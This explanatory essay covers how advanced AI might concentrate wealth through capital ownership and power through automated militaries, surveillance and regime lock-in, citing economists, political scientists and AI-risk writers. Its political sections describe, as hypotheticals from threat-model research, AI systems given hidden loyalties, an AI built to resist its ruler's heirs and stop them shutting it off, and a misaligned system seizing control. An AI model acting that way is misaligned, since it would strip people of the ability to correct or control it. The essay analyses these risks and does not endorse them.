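If machines learn to decide and check as well as people do, wages could become a small part of national income, and people's incomes would then depend mainly on what they own. Someone with shares in the machines could become very rich, while an equally able neighbour without property would have little to sell that anyone wanted.

### Why ownership would become decisive

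*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, 2024) argues that people who hold a lot of capital when AI replaces labour will have a permanent advantage. Capital here means factories, data centres and software, as well as the money that buys them. At present the rich have to share their income with people whose work they need. Once AI can do that work, the rich can run copies of the best AI worker in a data centre instead.

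*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. In 2013 Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. His critics replied that the process corrects itself, because investment raises labour's share of income when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports the critics for the United States. They conclude that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because investment would no longer raise labour's share once machines needed no workers.

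Wealth is much more unequal than income. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from property, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to 0.75. The highest income coefficient they know of for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect the American one to go above 0.75 because the poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which aren't used to build or run machines.

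Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise greatly but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. That would require machines to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital to outgrow labour forever. Capital can keep growing only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value plus the 3 to 5 per cent a year that savers want in return for delaying their spending. Fast progress makes this harder because equipment goes out of date sooner. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI processors lose 30 per cent of their value a year, so a new one would have to earn about 35 per cent of its price annually. If land or energy ran short, returns could fall below that level and capital would stop growing.

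Albrecht is right that property's share of income can rise without ever reaching 100 per cent, but ownership would become very important well below that level. If labour's share fell from 60 to 30 per cent, property would bring in the other 70 per cent, and a family that owned nothing would have to live on its part of labour's 30 per cent. Its wages could still rise if the economy grew fast enough.

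The economist Alex Imas thinks labour may keep a large share of income because people value things that a person made. In a conversation Patel published in June 2026, Imas describes an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print if a human had made it than if AI had, but the human print lost much of its value when there were 500 copies. Trammell replies that such tastes might count for less over time. People who like human service will spend money on it, while people who always want more machines will reinvest and end up with most of the wealth. Their spending will then determine how much human work is worth.

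### How fortunes diverge

Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn a 10 per cent return on it. One reinvests 90 per cent of the return and the other 50 per cent, so their wealth grows at 9 and 5 per cent a year. If *r* is the return and *s* is the fraction of it that a family reinvests, then a fortune of *W*₀ grows in *t* years to

*W* = *W*₀ × e^(*srt*).

The ratio between the two fortunes is therefore e^((*s*₁ − *s*₂)*rt*). After 50 years it is e^(0.4 × 0.1 × 50) = e², or about 7.4, and after 100 years about 55. The second family's wealth also grows, to 12 times its original amount after 50 years. The table shows how other conditions would change the result.

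| Change to the example | First family's growth (% a year) | Second family's growth (% a year) | Ratio after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | 5 | 7.4 |
| Both pay a 40% tax on their returns | 5.4 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Only the first pays a yearly tax of 4% of its wealth | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The first gives away a tenth of its return and reinvests 80% | 8 | 5 | 4.5 |
| The first divides its wealth among four heirs every 30 years | 4.4 per heir | 5 | 0.7 per heir |
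| The first earns 12% | 10.8 | 5 | 18 |
| Competition halves both returns | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Both returns triple to 30% | 27 | 15 | 403 |

A tax at the same rate for everyone only slows the divergence. A tax whose rate rises with wealth can stop it, but owners can escape by investing elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she sends all her new investment to the other, that country will have twice as much of her capital as the one that raised its tax after around a decade with returns of 5 per cent, but within a year with returns of 100 per cent. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, because they would not need suitable workers nearby as factories do now.

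Gifts reduce a fortune just as spending does, so regular giving matters more than a single donation. A family whose wealth grows at 9 per cent a year can give away a tenth of it and be as rich as before in about 14 months.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to L Rudolf L on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers division among heirs as one way to limit this concentration of wealth. Four heirs in each generation would cancel the thrifty family's whole advantage at a 10 per cent return, but not at 30 per cent, because wealth per heir would still grow by about 22 per cent a year. Alexander also points out that some families would avoid dividing their fortunes, so the problem would remain. If lifespans stay fixed, every fortune must still change hands, and heirs have often squandered what they inherited. Trammell and Patel expect owners to guard against this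 with trusts that leave wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly.

Large fortunes may earn higher returns than small ones. Piketty found that the endowments of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned about 10 per cent a year after inflation between 1980 and 2010, while American university endowments below $100 million earned about 6 per cent. Big investors can afford better managers and can invest in private companies that are closed to the public. Small investors may also find it harder to tell which investments are sound. *Keeping Capital is the Challenge* argues that capital will keep its value only if reliable information remains available.

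Competition between AI firms would lower their profits. Imas contrasts electricity, where most of the benefit went to users, with social media, where the platforms kept it. He thinks AI could resemble electricity if freely available models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep little of the benefit from their innovations also suggests that most of it could go to users. But in an automated economy, many of those users would be other companies, whose profits would go to their shareholders.

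Fast growth worries Trammell and Patel because higher returns magnify differences in saving, as the last row of the table shows. A saving habit that hardly matters over a lifetime at 2 per cent could determine who owns nearly everything at 30 per cent. No economy has sustained such returns for 50 years, and shortages of land or energy might prevent one from doing so.

### Why fewer people would rise

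Money cannot easily buy talent today. L Rudolf L gives the example of Samuel Langley, who had ample funds to build an aeroplane but lost the race to the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop. Investors give founders large stakes in new companies because they need the founders' talent. But if an AI could do a founder's work, anyone who could pay for the computing could run a copy. A venture capital fund might start hundreds of companies this way and keep all the shares.

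New fortunes would then stop displacing old ones. Trammell and Patel note that much of each year's growth comes from small firms that expand very fast, and that founders and early employees own a share of these firms. If software did the founders' work, the software's owners would keep that share. Ordinary families could also no longer save from wages and retire on the proceeds, as they usually do now. A child's position would depend on how much her parents had, how many children shared it and how much they passed on, and her education would not affect her income.

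Saving would be a slow way to catch up. Suppose a young woman has a thousandth of a rich family's wealth, lives on a government allowance and reinvests her whole 10 per cent return. If the family earns the same return and reinvests half of it, her wealth grows 5 percentage points faster, and she or her heirs will catch up in about 138 years. If the family reinvests 90 per cent, catching up will take about 690 years.

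She could take bigger risks instead, but that would usually fail. Suppose she can keep repeating a bet with a 60 per cent chance of doubling her stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. If she always stakes a fifth of her wealth, it will grow by about 2 per cent a round in the long run. If she stakes two-fifths, it will slowly shrink, and if she stakes everything, she will soon be ruined. The Kelly rule, a formula investors use, gives the stake with the highest long-run growth, which here is a fifth. Trammell and Patel argue that most wealth will eventually belong to people who invest roughly as the rule recommends. Those who start far behind have to risk more than the rule recommends to have any chance of catching up, and they will probably go broke.

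Readers of L Rudolf L's essay on the internet forum LessWrong doubted that society would become so static. One pointed out that new companies often beat richer ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic had overtaken Google at the time despite its money, data and chips. Another observed that Roman emperors and medieval lords had also believed their position was permanent. Established companies make bad decisions, and owners with ordinary human failings might go on making them. However, a new company that beat Google in an automated economy would belong to whoever had paid for its machines, so the rich could replace one another while hardly anyone else became rich.

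### Land and other scarce inputs

The owners of land could gain more than the owners of machines. Robots can build more robots, so competition will tend to push down what each one earns, but nobody can build another sunny plain next to a port. Ricardo explained in 1817 how such sites earn rent. If a solar farm on a good site produces $1,000 more a year than one on the worst site still worth using, operators will bid up to $1,000 a year for the good site. If growing demand for energy forces them to use even worse sites, the rent on the good one will rise, although its owner has done nothing to improve it.

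So far there is little sign of this on a large scale. Trammell and Patel estimate that around 5 per cent of world income goes to natural resources, much less than in the distant past. They expect this share to stay low for a long time, then approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the available land.

Alexander expects land on Earth to become far more valuable, because a growing population cannot make more of it. Trammell and Patel agree about the most beautiful beaches, which are positional goods, but not about ordinary houses. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a typical house's value comes from the building or being near other people. They think both will matter less, so homeowners would be unwise to rely on their houses to make them rich.

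Tenants could still lose part of any allowance to landlords. If everyone in a crowded city received $10,000 more a year and nobody could build more homes, tenants would compete for the same flats, and much of the money would go to rent. But people without jobs would be freer to move somewhere cheap, which would limit how much landlords could charge.

Chips are also scarce, though manufacturers can make more of them. In the June conversation, Patel said that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since. Smarter models had made computing more useful. Chip owners can earn very high profits until supply catches up, whereas rent on land can last as long as demand does.

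### Who owns AI now

Most shares in American companies belong to a small part of the population, as Trammell and Patel show with figures for 2023.

| American households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock owned by households (%) |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54 |
| Next 9% | 39 |
| Next 40% | 6 |
| Poorest 50% | 1 |

The Gini coefficient would be 0.9 even if everyone within each group owned the same amount. The figures match the Federal Reserve's, which count most workplace pensions separately. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke estimated that retirement plans and accounts held about 30 per cent of American shares in 2019 and foreign investors about 40 per cent. Pension savers in many countries therefore own small parts of Google's parent company, Microsoft and Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. But people build up pensions from their wages, so the next generation could not do the same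 if it had no jobs.

Ownership of the leading AI developers has been narrower. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and any further profit was to go to a non-profit. Alexander considered this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be and criticised the plan to abandon it. OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Microsoft's shares trade publicly, so anyone whose index fund holds them indirectly owns a small part of OpenAI.

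Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. By June 2026 Trammell was less worried about this trend. He said that, excluding the smallest firms, private companies still made up well under 20 per cent of total company value, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably sell shares to the public soon. Public sales would let more people invest in AI, but they would not help the roughly one quarter of Americans with no net wealth.

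Data centres are concentrated in a few countries. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in their sample of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. They estimated that companies owned roughly 80 per cent of the sample's total computing power. Foreign investors hold stakes throughout the industry. Funds from Japan and the Persian Gulf have invested in American AI developers, and foreign investors own most of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips.

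Countries with little capital could fall permanently behind once robots undercut the cheap labour that has helped poorer ones catch up. Trammell and Patel argue that differences in income between countries would then roughly follow differences in capital per person. Minerals and oil would help only a few countries. Even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would receive only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources. Trammell advises poorer countries to invest in the AI supply chain now, through state funds or by helping their citizens buy shares, though the countries that most need to do this have the least to invest.

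L Rudolf L warns of a caste system based on country of birth. Governments might support their own citizens but would find it hard to do the same for foreigners, and they would have less reason to admit immigrants once nobody needed their work.

### The "permanent underclass"

By 2026 some well-paid people in Silicon Valley had begun to worry that they had only a few years left to get rich before joining a "permanent underclass". In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander told them to find something better to worry about. He thinks a few owners are unlikely to end up ruling everyone else, and that even if they did, "you'll be fine". He notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, and jokes that if civilisation spans galaxies, the worst outcome is therefore owning a moon in one of Amodei's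 galaxies.

The serious argument behind the joke is that enormous inequality is compatible with everyone being rich. L Rudolf L agrees that sufficiently strong AI could end material poverty. He calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 per cent of their wealth to people abroad, their fortunes would have to double 16 times before the gift came to $500,000 for each person on Earth. That would take 16 years if wealth doubled annually, but about 123 years at the thrifty family's 9 per cent. Most people now alive would be dead by then, so his example depends on very fast growth.

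Some people would resent the inequality even if they were rich, because of the concern with rank that Solnick and Hemenway measured. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi writes that he would happily let others own galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now. He is more concerned that great wealth could turn into political power.

Wealth that depends on somebody else's goodwill is also insecure. A LessWrong reader sided with L Rudolf L against Alexander because generosity towards distant strangers depends on culture, which advanced AI might change in unpredictable ways. The generous millionaires in the experiments by Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy gave small sums once, not enough to support a whole population for centuries.

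*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes how charity from robot owners might last. If the owners valued one another's cooperation, they could all expect each other to give and stop cooperating with anyone who didn't. A shock or a new bargain among the owners could end this arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. They consider a government allowance somewhat more secure because citizens can vote, and owning shares safer still because shareholders can vote on how a company is run and receive dividends wherever the company moves.

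People can also sell their shares. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticises a scenario in which some people buy up others' claims to galaxies, leaving an underclass that is rich by today's standards. It points out that whoever designs the claims can decide whether they are tradable. A ban on selling would protect owners from rash decisions but also stop them from moving their money out of a failing company. Ownership is worth something only if property rights last, and both Zvi and *On Owning Galaxies* doubt that those rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence.

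Trammell and Ho also note, as a reason for optimism, that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose work employers do not value highly, including the disabled and especially the elderly. So dependence does not always lead to neglect. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Someone who lived on an owner's gifts, with no vote, no shares and no work to withhold, could do nothing if the gifts stopped.

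## A small group rules and cannot be removed

People who still controlled a government would not have to live on gifts from the owners of the machines, because a government can tax the owners. It can also imprison them. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in 2003, but his money did not protect him from people who commanded police and soldiers, and he spent ten years in custody. But nobody can tax or arrest a ruler whose forces always obey him. If those forces are machines, his subjects may have no way to remove him, even if he owns little on paper and they live comfortably.

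### Why rulers have needed other people

David Hume observed in 1741 that rulers cannot rely on force alone, because the people they rule are always stronger than they are. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to win the support of the soldiers who enforced his orders.

Soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Officials and workers can also refuse to cooperate. When right-wing troops occupied Berlin in March 1920, senior civil servants ignored the new government's orders, the central bank would not give it money, and millions of workers went on strike. The new government gave up after four days. Refusal does not always work. In 1989 a Chinese general declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing,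 but the government found other commanders who would.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. They think this is partly because nonviolent campaigns attract more people and persuade more soldiers and officials to change sides. If so, ordinary people have resisted rulers most effectively by refusing to cooperate, which works only if the ruler needs their cooperation.

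AI could remove a ruler's need for other people's cooperation. Armed robots could replace soldiers, and AI systems could collect taxes, keep records and watch for dissent. The East German secret police employed about 91,000 people full-time to watch 16 million, and still relied on well over 100,000 informers. With software that understands speech, a tiny staff could monitor everyone. Full automation would also let a ruler live on what machines produce, as some rulers live on oil, so a general strike would not reduce his income. He might not even have to replace everybody, if he needed so few people that he could pay them all well and watch them closely.

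In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes this as the end of a dependence between classes that has existed throughout history. He adds that rulers could distract people with virtual worlds so that fewer would want to protest. He presents all this as an unlikely catastrophe worth preparing for.

### Why elites gave people the vote

Carvalho's argument builds on a theory of how democracy arose. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that rich elites let the poor vote, even though poor voters could be expected to tax them, because the elites feared revolution and had no other believable way to promise to share their wealth.

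An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. Suppose four-fifths of a country's people are poor and earn $10,000 a year each, while the rest earn $60,000, so the average is $20,000. In a democracy, the poor majority would set the highest tax that did not drive business underground, say 50 per cent, and divide the money equally among everyone. Each poor person would then have $15,000. In a revolution, the poor would seize everything and destroy half of it in the process, which would leave them $12,500 each. They therefore prefer democracy to revolution, and revolution to their present income.

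The elite would rather keep power and pay the poor the same transfers as a democracy would, but only while they are dangerous. The poor can revolt only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war, and they know that the payments will stop when the danger passes. Let *q* be the chance that they can revolt in any given year, and suppose they value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. The elite's offer is then worth as much to them as a steady income of

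15,000 − 0.9 × (1 − *q*) × 5,000 dollars.

If workers can revolt in one year out of five, the offer is worth $11,400 to them. That is less than revolution would bring, so the elite has to give them the vote. If they can revolt in three years out of five, the offer is worth $13,200 and they accept it. The threshold is about 44 per cent of years. Workers organised well enough to threaten revolution frequently may therefore get welfare instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe and an early welfare state, but did not become a full democracy until 1919. They have since corrected their formal statement of when the elite gives in, but the elite still has difficulty making a believable promise.

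If *q* falls to zero, the elite pays nothing and shares no power. The threat can also disappear while revolt is still possible, if revolt would leave the poor worse off. In the example, a revolution that destroyed more than 60 per cent of the economy would leave them with less than the $10,000 they already had. Full automation would also take away most of that $10,000, giving them a much stronger motive to revolt. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that revolutions always succeed, and an army of machines might defeat all of them.

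Acemoglu and Robinson also assume in this model that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, they allow for coups, because the rich still have a reason to oppose democracy after granting it. They point to many military coups in Latin America that aimed to reduce redistribution. People who already have the vote could therefore lose it if nobody had to fear their anger.

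### Other explanations of democracy

Sweden fits the theory well. Conservatives there blocked votes for all men in 1917, then accepted them in late 1918, when workers were protesting during an economic crisis and revolution had broken out in Germany. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives earlier examples. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all made democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

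Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations for why elites extended the vote. Elites may have come to believe in equal rights, but Enlightenment ideas were well known across Europe long before Sweden and Germany became democratic. Parties may have wanted new voters, but the British Conservatives lost the election after their own 1867 reform. The middle class may have wanted allies against the aristocracy, but most of its politicians feared that poor voters would tax them too. Acemoglu and Robinson do accept that changing values mattered for women's suffrage, since the suffragettes could not have started a revolution. Elites can evidently share power without fearing revolution, at least when they lose little by it.

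Critics have disputed the evidence for the theory. *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne, 2024) argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread the prime minister Earl Grey, whom they quote as saying that he reformed Parliament in 1832 to prevent revolution. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* cites research showing that states could not collect redistributive taxes before they extended the vote, so elites may never have been able to offer temporary payments instead.

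Daniel Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) makes the broader criticism that deliberate choice, for any reason, could explain at most about a third of all transitions to democracy since 1800. In more than two-thirds, rulers lost control through mistakes, such as starting a war that ended in defeat or calling an election they expected to win. The exact shares depend on what counts as a transition, and published lists contain anywhere from 51 to 183, according to Treisman's essay of the same title in *Asterisk*.

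How AI would affect democracy depends on which explanation is right. If rulers shared power because they needed soldiers, which is another theory Treisman examines, robot armies would remove that reason just as they would remove the fear of revolt. If values were the cause, democracy might survive even if ordinary people lost their bargaining power. If Treisman is right, much depends on whether AI prevents rulers from making mistakes. A superintelligent adviser could warn a dictator that he would lose an election or a war, although a vain man might ignore the warning. And mistakes brought democracy only where other people were strong enough to take advantage of them.

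### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways to seize power with AI. They worry most about people who already hold high positions, such as heads of government, generals and leaders of AI companies.

A leader could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to the law. He could do this gradually and openly, giving good reasons such as cost or national security, until nobody was left who might refuse an illegal order. A developer could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, which would become dangerous once armies and ministries were using them. A few people inside a company or government might also control far more capable AI than anyone else, giving them the equivalent of millions of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers. An elected leader might combine these methods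 and weaken courts and elections one step at a time, without any single event that was clearly a coup.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several independent bodies share access to the most capable ones. An army of machines that reliably refused illegal orders would be better protection than human soldiers, who may be frightened or bribed.

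But this protection depends on whoever controls the training and the law. Hitler got dictatorial powers through an act of parliament in March 1933, after arresting or intimidating many of the members who would have voted against it. Machines that followed the law to the letter might have obeyed him from then on. Developers could train them to protect elections and courts even against a new law, but then the machines would be deciding which laws were valid. Human soldiers also differ, so a usurper can seldom be sure how many will follow him. A thousand copies of one AI system will probably all refuse or all obey, and someone who secretly changed the original could take control of the entire army at once.

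A usurper would also need to trust his AI systems. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who used AI to seize a country would make it easy for a misaligned system to keep the country for itself, because he could not easily use people to control the system. This might deter a cautious plotter, but someone who expected a rival to act first might take the risk.

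### How a regime might become permanent

Most groups that have seized power have eventually lost it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could end this pattern. He borrows a definition of lock-in from Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world, such as who governs it, becomes locked in when the range of its likely long-run outcomes shrinks sharply and stays small. The feature may still change within that smaller range.

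MacAskill describes how a dominant power could lock in a constitution. The power would train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the system authority over every police and military machine. It would store copies of the system in many places so that no accident or attack could destroy them all. Because AI systems may change as they learn, the power would also periodically restart the original to check that its successors still had the same aims. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

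MacAskill suggests that a regime could secure itself in stages. Rulers who were secure for 10 years could use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, and then for another 40. If they had a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each term, they would have about a 70 per cent chance of surviving seven terms, or 1,270 years. If they faced the same 5 per cent risk every decade instead, their chance of lasting a thousand years would be only about 0.6 per cent. The argument therefore depends on whether security keeps growing. Stalin and Mao also used their first years in power to crush opposition, but this did not make their successors steadily safer. MacAskill replies that past rulers lacked the necessary technology. This is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it.

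Some of his mechanisms require human nature to change. He imagines rulers who live forever, people who edit their own beliefs, and citizens designed to love the regime. If human nature did not change, every generation would be born with the same dislike of being dominated that Boehm found among foragers. A permanent regime would have to watch, persuade or frighten each new generation. AI might make this easy, but the regime would stay vulnerable to any failure in its machines.

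MacAskill also expects such a regime to be worse than rule by an average person, because people who fight their way to supreme power are more likely to be cruel or narcissistic. A dictator could later change his mind and give up power, but he would not have to let anyone around him argue for it.

### Rivals at home and abroad

Dictators have usually had more to fear from their colleagues than from the public. Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed 11 per cent. Juntas are especially unstable because each member commands his own troops. Other officers carry out most removals of military rulers, and military rulers facing an economic crisis or mass protest often negotiate their withdrawal from government.

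*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010. It distinguishes the fall of a leader from the fall of a regime, because a colleague often takes over and keeps the same system going. About half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy.

| Type of autocracy | Average duration (years) |
|---|---|
| Military | about 9 |
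| Personal rule by one leader | about 15 |
| Single party | about 23 |

These averages understate how long the most durable regimes last, because some, including China's, are still in power. Even so, regimes that last 23 years on average have about a 4 per cent chance of falling in any year. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need to reduce that yearly risk to about one-sixtieth of that level.

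AI could remove several of the usual causes of a regime's collapse. A dictator who commanded every machine would have no generals to betray him. *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes, 1999) reports strong evidence that regimes of all kinds are more likely to change during economic downturns. One reason may be that supporters desert rulers who can no longer pay them. Machines need no wages, so a ruler who relied on them instead of people would not face this risk.

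Rivalry would be harder to avoid in a group. If ten people each controlled a tenth of the robot army, each might fear, like a member of a junta, that the others were about to combine against him. If they put all the machines under one command, whoever held it could get rid of the other nine. They could try to require several members to approve every order, as some banks require two keys to open a vault, but they would then have to trust whoever built the system that enforced the rule. The same fears could also prevent a takeover. Ministers, generals and company heads who saw one man collecting control of the machines would have good reason to stop him while he still needed them. This is probably the strongest protection that does not depend on ordinary people, but it protects only against rule by one person, because those who stop him may then share power among themselves.

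Competition between countries provides another check. Defeat in 1945 ended the regimes in Germany and Japan, and a dictatorship that blocked useful inventions might fall behind its neighbours. However, foreign intervention accounts for only about 5 per cent of the removals Svolik counted. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, with help from China and, later, its own nuclear weapons, although the country is much poorer than South Korea. MacAskill points out that if advanced technology made defence much easier than attack, each regime could hold its territory indefinitely. Rulers might also protect one another, as when the Russian tsar sent troops in 1849 to help Austria crush a revolution in Hungary. AI systems could enforce a treaty to provide such help.

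Competition between states also used to help ordinary people, but AI might reverse that effect. States that wanted strong armies and industries had to educate their people and keep them healthy. A state that relied on robots and data centres to compete would have more reason to spend its money on those than on its people. So competition between states makes a single worldwide tyranny less likely, but does little to prevent permanent minority rule inside each country.

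### When the ruler dies

If lifespans stay fixed, even a ruler with completely obedient machines will die. But a ruler's death has often changed less than his opponents hoped. Geddes and colleagues write that the Islamic extremists who killed Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, wanted to end his secular regime. Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the regime continued. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz (2016) studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases.

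The regimes most like the one that AI could create may be less secure. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) concludes that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he had concentrated great power in his own hands. Someone who personally commanded every machine would have more power than any dictator in history. When he died, the first person to gain control of the command system could take all of that power, so his relatives and advisers would have strong reason to fight over it.

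A ruler's aims can also be abandoned after his death, even if his regime survives. The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for 38 years after Stalin's death, but within three years his successors had released huge numbers of prisoners and denounced him. Francisco Franco believed he had arranged everything for after his death. He chose Prince Juan Carlos as his heir and had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections in June 1977 with the new king's support.

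Franco's heir did not preserve his regime, but an AI system might have. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and putting copies of it in every important post. He also considers uploading Stalin's brain, but that, unlike training an imitation, would count as changing human nature. The AI copies could run the country for centuries as Stalin would have wanted, or at least as his recorded words and decisions suggested. They would still have to apply his opinions to problems he had never thought about, and nobody could ask him whether they had it right.

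The ruler's heirs would be a greater difficulty. If they can change the AI's instructions, his aims will last only as long as every generation of heirs agrees with them, and Juan Carlos shows how quickly one person can undo a plan. To prevent this, the ruler would have to build an AI that refuses his heirs' orders and stops them from switching it off. His aims might then last a very long time, but no human would be ruling the country.

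## Machines produce plenty and it is widely shared

People who own nothing and hold no power would not necessarily be poor. If machines produced enough, whoever controlled the output could support everyone else with a very small share of it. Most hopes for shared abundance rest on this argument.

### How cheap sharing could become

The world produces about $115 trillion of goods and services a year, or $14,000 for each of its 8.2 billion people. If output grew tenfold, 5 per cent of it would equal half of today's total and give everyone now alive about $7,000 a year. If output per person grows by a factor *g* and its owners give up a fraction *t* of it, each person can receive *t* × *g* times today's average income. Paying everyone today's average would take 10 per cent of output after tenfold growth and 1 per cent after hundredfold growth. Output grows tenfold in about 116 years at 2 per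 cent a year, 24 years at 10 per cent, and 13 years at 20 per cent.

Many workers might not need support. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points out that labour's income is national output multiplied by labour's share, so it can hold steady while the share falls if output grows enough. He uses scenarios that Anthropic's economists published in September 2026. In the most extreme one, American output in 2030 is 32.4 per cent higher than it would be without AI, and labour's share falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent. Since 1.324 × 0.452 is about 0.60, workers as a group earn about as much as they would without AI. Capital's income rises by 81 per cent, according to Inc. Russia. El Colombiano's *La IA podría dejar sin empleo a uno de cada cinco trabajadores* notes that Anthropic published the scenarios without independent peer review and does not claim that any of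 them is likely.

The further labour's share of output falls, the more output must grow to make up for it. At a share of 5 per cent, output would have to be twelve times what it would have been without AI. Even in Anthropic's scenario, office and professional workers lose, and restoring their total pay would take about 9 per cent of output. The company's economists know of no precedent for compensating people on that scale for a change in technology. Tabarrok replies that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of output in 2020, and that Britain paid slave-owners roughly 5 per cent of its output after abolition. The British example is not very reassuring, because the money went to people with influence in Parliament and none went to the freed slaves.

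Governments would also need different taxes. Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that rich countries rely mainly on taxing labour income, which may shrink just when people most need redistribution. Tabarrok suggests moving taxes from wages to spending. If workers did 45 per cent of the spending, each dollar of tax moved would save them a dollar in wage tax and cost them 45 cents in spending tax.

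But people do not always share, even when sharing costs little. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. Giving each of them the full $3 a day would cost around half a per cent of world output. Wars and corrupt officials would make the money hard to deliver, but they do not explain why rich countries have never offered it.

### Amodei's hopes and later worries

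Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives a well-known optimistic account of what AI could do for the world, assuming millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He guesses that about half of the resulting health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, partly because some measures, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine, are easy to distribute.

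Amodei was less confident about incomes. Output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In his "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20 per cent a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income in 5 to 10 years. It would probably take the full ten, because at that rate $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, or less if the population grows. He also saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy.

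By January 2026 Amodei was more worried. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that democracy depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and may stop working if that need disappears. He calls for progressive taxation and warns billionaires that if they do not support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob", though this warning has force only while the public can still threaten them.

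Amodei and Anthropic's six other founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Fortune (2026) estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, so the gifts would come to about $21 billion, or $2.50 for each person on Earth. Even if their wealth grew a hundredfold, the gifts would cover only a single payment of about $250 per person. Supporting people for life would therefore take taxes, or gifts from far richer owners.

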